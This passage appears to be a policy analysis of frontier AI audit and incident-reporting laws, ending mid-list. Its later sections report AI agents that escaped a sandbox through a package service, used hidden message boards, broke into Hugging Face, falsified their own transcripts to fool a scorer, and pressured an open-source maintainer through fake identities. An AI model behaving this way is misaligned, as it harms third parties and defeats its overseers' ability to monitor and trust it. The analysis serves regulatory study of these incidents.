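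At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only the AAL-2 conclusion would answer the question about the safety committee.

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice in January 2026 at AAL-1. They count the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits to reach that level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment, but considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

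The Illinois Act does not specify a level. An auditor must examine internal controls across the company, which is closer to AAL-2, but could do this mainly by reading documents the developer selected and interviewing a few managers. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat any evaluation or check that the model described in the documents is the one customers use. Each report's description of its methods will therefore matter as much as its conclusion, provided the developer does not redact too much of that description.

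Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating one well-run product as representative of the company. A developer may carefully monitor its public model while keeping an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An audit of the public model could be accurate and still give a misleading impression of the company.

### Penalties and the enforcement record

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
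|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | Attorney General and DIGIT |
| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | As in New York | Attorney General; the state agency for disclosure statements |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
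| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately; $10,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |

New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki. The amendments cut both by 90%. Members of the public cannot sue under the Illinois Act or New York's, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

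The state penalties are small for the companies that would pay them. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about the same as that fine, so a developer that skipped its first Illinois audit might lose no money. But it would probably commit further violations by failing to publish the audit report, and it would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

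In the EU, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a 30-day violation could cost $30 million.

The enforcement record is short because the duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun and the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months. In California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows a likely difficulty. To penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the Attorney General must first establish what a document written by the developer required.

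### Objections to auditing, and the replies

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist specifically for frontier AI safety, where Brundage and colleagues found only emerging norms. Two auditors could therefore apply different tests to the same company and disagree about whether it had substantially complied.

This objection matters less for the Illinois audit, because an auditor can check many framework commitments with existing methods, such as whether a committee met before a release. It applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which would have to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of catastrophe. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to judge whether they were adequate before granting a licence. Developers could then choose the most lenient licensed IVO unless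 the regulations prevented it.

Like paid evaluators, auditors have a conflict of interest because developers pay them. Illinois prohibits bonuses for favourable reports, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The FRONTIER Act would add rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, but the developer would still choose its IVO. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from fees charged to developers. This would be a fairly modest change for Illinois, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act.

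#### What financial auditing shows

Supporters of AI auditing often cite financial auditing, which outside firms have done for decades. That record is good evidence that auditors can keep secrets, but weaker evidence that they will confront a client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors, restricting the other services they could sell to audit clients, and making a committee of the client's directors responsible for hiring them. Illinois has none of these safeguards, apart from whatever its ban on financial interests covers.

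A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that the company did not write, whereas a frontier AI auditor mostly checks a company against its own promises. A financial auditor can also confirm many of the figures with banks and customers, but a dangerous AI ability that nobody tested for may leave no record. Even in finance, a clean audit opinion does not mean that a company is well run or a good investment.

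#### Too few auditors, and weaker promises

The work requires people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and most people who understand the models work for developers or for the small organisations that test them. The 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Few companies will need an Illinois audit, so the shortage may be manageable there. But the Illinois Act, unlike the EU Code's rule on external evaluators, makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. Its duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take on a client.

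The most troubling objection is that audits may lead developers to promise less. A developer that commits to ten tests and completes nine has to explain the missing test, but it probably wouldn't have to if it had committed only to "appropriate testing". Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer the vaguer wording. It also advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the audit.

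Illinois, like California, requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so outsiders can see when a company weakens a commitment. But a company whose framework is vague from the start has no change to justify, and the Illinois Act sets no minimum standard for the commitments. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

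## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how quickly?

An auditor reports once a year, so a regulator that relied on audits alone could learn of a serious failure many months late. The state laws and the EU Code of Practice therefore also require developers to report certain incidents soon after they happen. A reporting rule has five parts. In New York's rule on loss of control, they are:

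- the kind of event (a developer loses control of a frontier model);
- the severity of the harm (at least one death or bodily injury);
- the model's causal role (the loss of control must cause the injury);
- the knowledge that starts the clock (the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so);
- the deadline (72 hours).

Reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of a reportable incident, so the definitions matter more than the difference between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days.

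### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under SB 53, the California Legislature recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
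- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois Act list the same reportable incidents. Of these, only deception must be reported even when it causes no actual harm.

How severe the harm must be depends on the type of incident. For stolen weights or loss of control, one bodily injury is enough, even a minor one, but property damage does not count. Property damage does count towards a catastrophic risk, but the risk has probably not "materialised" until the harm passes the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of other companies' data without injuring anyone, the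 event might not be reportable in any of the three states unless the model also deceived its developer.

The statutes give little guidance on causation. For example, if a thief sells stolen weights to a broker, whose customer uses them a year later to attack a hospital, it is debatable whether the theft "results in" the patients' injuries.

California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, under which stolen weights also count if the theft leads to property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, so an employee who manages the risk of a purely financial loss from stolen weights can be protected even though the employer would not have to report the theft.

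### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms, which include a single death and serious damage to property. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on incidents, quotes this definition but covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Providers of those models mostly have to look to the Code, which sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

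| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

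A provider has longer to report a death than a power cut, presumably because the drafters set the shortest deadlines for events that can spread while the authorities wait, and allowed more time where it is hard to establish whether a model contributed. A signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, so it can't wait for proof. The deadlines have an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code's glossary doesn't define.

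The EU category covers many events that the state laws leave out. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to take his own life, a signatory would have ten days to report the death. None of the three states would require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model, nobody had tampered with its weights, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

### What starts the clock

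| Regime | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | Learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
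| EU Code of Practice | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday showing that a model switched off a monitor and hid the fact, and a safety committee concludes 11 days later that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the committee reached its conclusion, which would give it 26 days from the first evidence to report. Illinois leaves less room for this argument because the deadline runs from when the developer has the relevant facts, so delaying a conclusion doesn't gain it time. If the logs alone supported a reasonable belief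 that an incident had occurred, the report would be due that Thursday.

The New York Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is less clear because it lets the deadline run from a formal determination or from grounds for a reasonable belief. A developer will normally have those grounds before it makes a formal determination. If it could count from whichever came later, the words about reasonable belief would have little effect, so it is prudent to count from the earlier one.

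All of these rules depend on what the developer knows, which could give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. The European Commission's Code addresses this by requiring signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report problems. SB 53 leaves the method for finding incidents to a large developer's own framework.

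The duty to look for incidents matters because harm often happens at a customer's premises. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of people who had a problem with a consumer product: 81% reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, a developer that sells through other software firms may be the last to hear about a problem. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the three states, but the agencies only have to review developers' reports.

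#### Imminent danger

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. When a critical safety incident is about to put someone's life or physical safety in serious danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights on Monday and announce that they will use them to attack a water plant on Wednesday. Nobody has been injured yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and the rule does not apply. A responsible developer would call the police anyway, but the rule does not cover the period before anyone is hurt, when a warning would help most, except where the model has deceived its developer.

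It is also unclear whether a developer that has told the police must still file an ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule without explaining how the two rules interact, so the safe course is to tell the police and file the report. The EU Code has no separate rule for imminent danger, and its shortest deadline is two days.

### Stolen weights under each regime

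At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, a large developer's security team learns that an intruder has copied the weights of a frontier model. No one is injured. The developer operates in all three states, sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code.

| Regime | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, because there is no death or bodily injury | None |
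| New York RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | None |
| Illinois Act | No, for the same reason | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February |
| EU AI Act, for a provider outside the Code | Unclear | "Without undue delay", if the duty applies |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Yes, because unauthorised access to weights is enough | 09:00 on Thursday 4 February |

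In the EU, the Code names the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its glossary defines exfiltration to include copying by an "unauthorised actor" as well as by the model itself. The Code's deadlines therefore seem to cover a burglary in which a model is stolen, although they apply when a model's involvement "led to" an incident, wording that fits a theft of the model poorly. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft doesn't qualify until it leads to one of the harms on the Act's list. A signatory might try the same argument, since the Code gives the Act's definitions priority, but that would mean going back on a fairly explicit commitment.

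If the developer reported to the AI Office on 6 February, it would have to send an update by 6 March and at least every four weeks after that until it had resolved the incident. A final report would be due within 60 days of resolution, so by 31 May if the developer resolved the incident on 1 April. The Code does not require the developer to retrieve every copy of the stolen weights, which it can't do, but counts an incident as resolved once the provider has taken measures to put right the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

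Now suppose that on Monday 22 February the developer learns that someone used the stolen model in an attack on a hospital that injured a patient. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so the state deadlines begin. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 25 February and to California by Tuesday 9 March, 36 days after it learned of the theft.

#### Should a theft count before anyone gets hurt?

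According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this definition of a reportable incident with California's.

The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control. The theft itself would then be a critical safety incident, and because the thieves threatened the water plant, the 24-hour rule would require the developer to alert law enforcement within a day of discovering the theft.

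The injury condition keeps the number of reports low enough for a small agency to read them all, and it is fairly easy to apply. The FRONTIER Act's wording, by contrast, could produce many trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" to weights might include an employee who opens the wrong folder and copies nothing. The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so a developer would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that ignored an instruction to stop and ran for another ten seconds.

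But these are arguments for wording the rule better, for example by setting a minimum level of seriousness. Stolen weights are dangerous because nobody can recall them, and an authority can do much more to prevent an attack than to undo one. New York's original test would have screened out the employee with the wrong folder while still covering a real theft. California's narrow definitions have already mattered, since SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

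### What a report contains

A California incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's report has the same four parts. Illinois includes internal use in its reporting mechanism but not in its list of what a developer must disclose, which looks like an oversight. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require further information by regulation.

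After the hospital attack, the developer could probably meet California's reporting requirement with three sentences. They would say that an intruder copied the weights on or before 1 February, that someone later used the model in an attack that injured a patient, and that the theft therefore resulted in bodily injury.

An initial report under the EU Code is considerably longer. It covers:

- when the incident began and ended;
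- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved, and the available material on its involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
- what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do.

The provider can leave gaps in its first report as long as it records what it does not yet know. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The root cause analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This analysis suits an agent's attack on a website better than a theft, where the model may have produced no output and the useful part would be the account of which security measures failed.

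The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years.

### Who may read it

The public cannot obtain the reports under any of these regimes. All three states exempt them from their public records laws, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to them in the EU. California can share a report with its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and the reports remain exempt from disclosure by those bodies.

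Under the FRONTIER Act, only federal staff with a specific need to know could read the reports, along with any state attorneys general who had opted in to receive them.

The public gets only anonymised, aggregated summaries of incident reports. California's annual summaries start on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. The federal bill would require a similar report to Congress and the president by January 2028. Few companies train frontier models, so an agency may have to remove most of the detail to keep a developer anonymous. Most reportable incidents involve a death or injury, so there may be very little to summarise.

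Confidentiality can leave other developers unaware of a threat to them. If an intruder exploited a flaw in software that several laboratories use, they would all benefit from knowing about it within days, but none of the three statutes requires the state to warn them. There is also a good reason for secrecy in this case, because publishing the flaw before everyone had fixed it would help the next intruder.

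### Early and thin, or late and full?

An authority that hears about a theft early can help trace the thief or protect a likely target. But an early report can't say much, because after three days a developer may not know how the intruder got in or what else is missing. Writing the report also takes time from the people trying to contain the damage, and some early reports will be false alarms. A report that arrives after several months can explain the cause and help prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to help during the emergency.

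Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, in which the developer sends a short notice soon after discovery and details after investigating. The EU Code takes this approach. The state laws require the short notice but make later details optional: a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. New York and Illinois will therefore learn of an incident quickly but might receive no more information unless they ask.

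California's approach is harder to defend, because 15 days is slow for an emergency notice and the report contains too little detail for anyone to learn much about the cause. The extra time might help a developer make the difficult judgement of whether a model's deception really increased catastrophic risk, but it isn't needed to establish that someone has died.

#### Learning or accountability

The timing of reports is only one of the choices in designing a reporting system. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices:

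- the purpose of the system;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- which types of incident it covers;
- whether it covers only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what the recipient does with a report.

They exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so their conclusions apply more directly to loss of control than to stolen weights.

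The purpose of an incident reporting system influences most of the other choices about it. A system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same failure, or at accountability, so that those responsible face consequences. Wei and Heim find that few systems achieve both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

Wei and Heim's main example of a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected voluntary reports from people in the industry since 1975 and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports. The design does not work everywhere, since a similar programme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that competing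 AI developers would share information as willingly as the aviation industry does.

The frontier laws lean towards holding developers accountable. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer. In California, an emergency agency receives the report and the Attorney General brings any case, but SB 53 gives the developer no immunity for what it discloses. The EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine the provider.

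The penalty clauses in California and New York would not apply to a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident, but the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would apply to all frontier developers. Under that act, a developer that reported ten days late could be fined up to $10 million.

#### Near misses

A system that records only serious harm misses most of the evidence about what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The proportions for AI may differ, but when a developer loses control of a model without injuring anyone, other developers can still learn from the incident.

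None of the frontier regimes has a separate channel for reporting near misses. The EU Code calls for data on near misses when they are relevant to a serious incident. The deception category in the state laws is similar to near-miss reporting because it covers a warning sign before any harm occurs.

Wei and Heim report a consensus that companies should not be punished for near misses they report themselves. The FRONTIER Act would be consistent with this to some extent, since its incident penalties are for failing to report. Mandatory reporting is also easier to justify for a theft of weights than for most near misses, because the danger continues after the theft. The developer can't know for years whether someone will misuse the stolen model.

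#### Exceptions that companies can use

Clear definitions help both regulators and developers, although a clear exception can still do damage. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited vague rules on safety defects. One company told the US regulator that a problem was not related to safety, then later recalled cars for it.

Kesari (2023) studied state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Requiring companies to report to state attorneys general was followed by 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

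Legislators probably thought the encryption exemption was reasonable when they wrote it, since nobody can read encrypted data without the key. The injury condition in the frontier laws has a similar weakness, because it treats a theft as harmless until someone is injured, even when the thief already has everything needed to run the model.

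## Did the reporting rules cover the incidents of 2026?

The injury condition became relevant in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to leave their test environment, and Hugging Face was not involved in the test. California officials nevertheless concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Two other incidents, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one on an Australian government website, also seem to fall outside the US state laws.

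### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. An agent succeeds if it breaks into a target program and retrieves a "flag", data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its released products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection, and installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

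Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They misused Artifactory to leave each other messages, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and searched for information about the benchmark that might help.

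The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs have by now reached the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity and the agents' messages. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
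| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator access and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems, using credentials they found online and previously unknown flaws. |
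| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19–20 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity. The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |
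| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, publish an independent one. |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

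In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had wanted the test solutions, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The scorer made no such check. The difference between these accounts has some legal importance, because agents trying to fool a scorer have a reason to falsify their own records.

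### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the breach caused none of these. Only the fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer, could apply. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found every element of that definition uncertain.

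They thought the agents might have used deception against OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and nothing public at that point showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report later supplied some of the missing evidence. The agents researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and some made a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

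The deception must also serve to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. But a false transcript can mislead anyone who reads it, including the staff who monitor the agents, so the case that the deception meets this requirement is stronger now than it was in July.

The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena say the exemption arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. This broader reading gives too little weight to the words "this behavior". If any evaluation were enough, the exemption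 would also cover a model that deceived its developer during a spelling test.

The breach is most likely to fail the requirement that an incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the financial harm was limited, that nobody was injured, and that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. The breach therefore fell well short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". A developer could have justified reporting the breach, but it could probably also have defended not reporting it.

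Arnold and Llerena also object to the rule's design. A developer has to judge whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether it must report, but often nobody can answer those questions without the information a report is supposed to produce.

#### What the authorities concluded

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days after the hearing. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their laws would probably have produced the same result if they had been in force.

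A California report would have added little in this case. Counting from 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August. It would have needed only a date and a few short statements, and OpenAI had already published more than that on 21 July. The lack of a report would matter more if a company wanted to keep an incident quiet.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. The most likely basis is the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which doesn't require an injury. But GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach as a loss of control, since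 it drops the injury condition.

### The UK institute's test

The second incident happened during a test by a government evaluator. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an exercise in which agents attacked a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off.

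In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

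AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It attributes the behaviour partly to its own mistakes, because some of the instructions it gave the agent suggested that no legitimate solution existed. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed.

None of the three state laws seems to require a report of this kind of incident. The laws bind developers, and the institute is an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI are developers, but the agent deceived a stranger rather than the company that trained it, and nobody was hurt. The EU Code probably did not apply either, because the attempts failed and caused none of the harms it lists. The institute published its account anyway, informed the code-hosting site GitHub and other affected parties, and planned an outside review by METR.

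Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and the attack on the open-source project fits that definition well. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in more than three months later, on 24 September. According to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), the agent accessed public and non-public files, but investigators did not believe at that stage that it had reached any personal information.

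Documents tabled in parliament show when much of the delay occurred. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

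Australia had no reporting law for frontier developers. The US state laws would probably not have applied either, because the intrusion caused no injury and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. A reporting law would normally also name the office that receives the notice, so that warnings about government websites are not sent to an inbox meant for the public.

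The incident prompted the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review, which the government released on 10 November, made 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Among them is mandatory reporting of misaligned AI behaviour, AI safety incidents and cyber incidents, including those that involve agents. The government has accepted all 18 and is considering criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful AI behaviour.

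Australia also plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027, with rapid incident reporting, independent model evaluations and civil penalties of an amount not yet specified. The word "mandated" is premature, since the government still has to consult before lawmakers draft a bill. If the bill covers misaligned behaviour that causes no harm, it will go much further than the US state laws, and the number of reports will depend heavily on how it defines "misaligned".

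### What voluntary disclosure achieved, and what it left out

OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaws its agents had found, so that JFrog could fix them for everyone. OpenAI also committed to notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed accounts. OpenAI's post-mortem is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Together, the two reports answer several questions that Arnold and Llerena had asked in July, such as how the sandbox worked, how OpenAI noticed the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

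Much less is known about the decisions OpenAI's staff made. The company acknowledges that early signals could have led to a faster response. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Mission Local that the independent report did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

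OpenAI had excluded them from the investigation. Its scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but METR says nearly every transcript it reviewed came from 7 July or later. METR did not examine the incidents during training in May, how OpenAI investigated the breach, or the company's planned fixes. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

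OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that in some decisions about drafting and redaction it considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But an investigator in this position cannot press a company very hard, which is an argument against letting the company choose the investigator and the scope of the investigation.

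Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain undisclosed. KQED raised the question in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta has since disclosed one, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

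### GovAI's seven recommendations

OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. GovAI sets out what stronger rules could contain. It recommends that policymakers in the EU and the US states:
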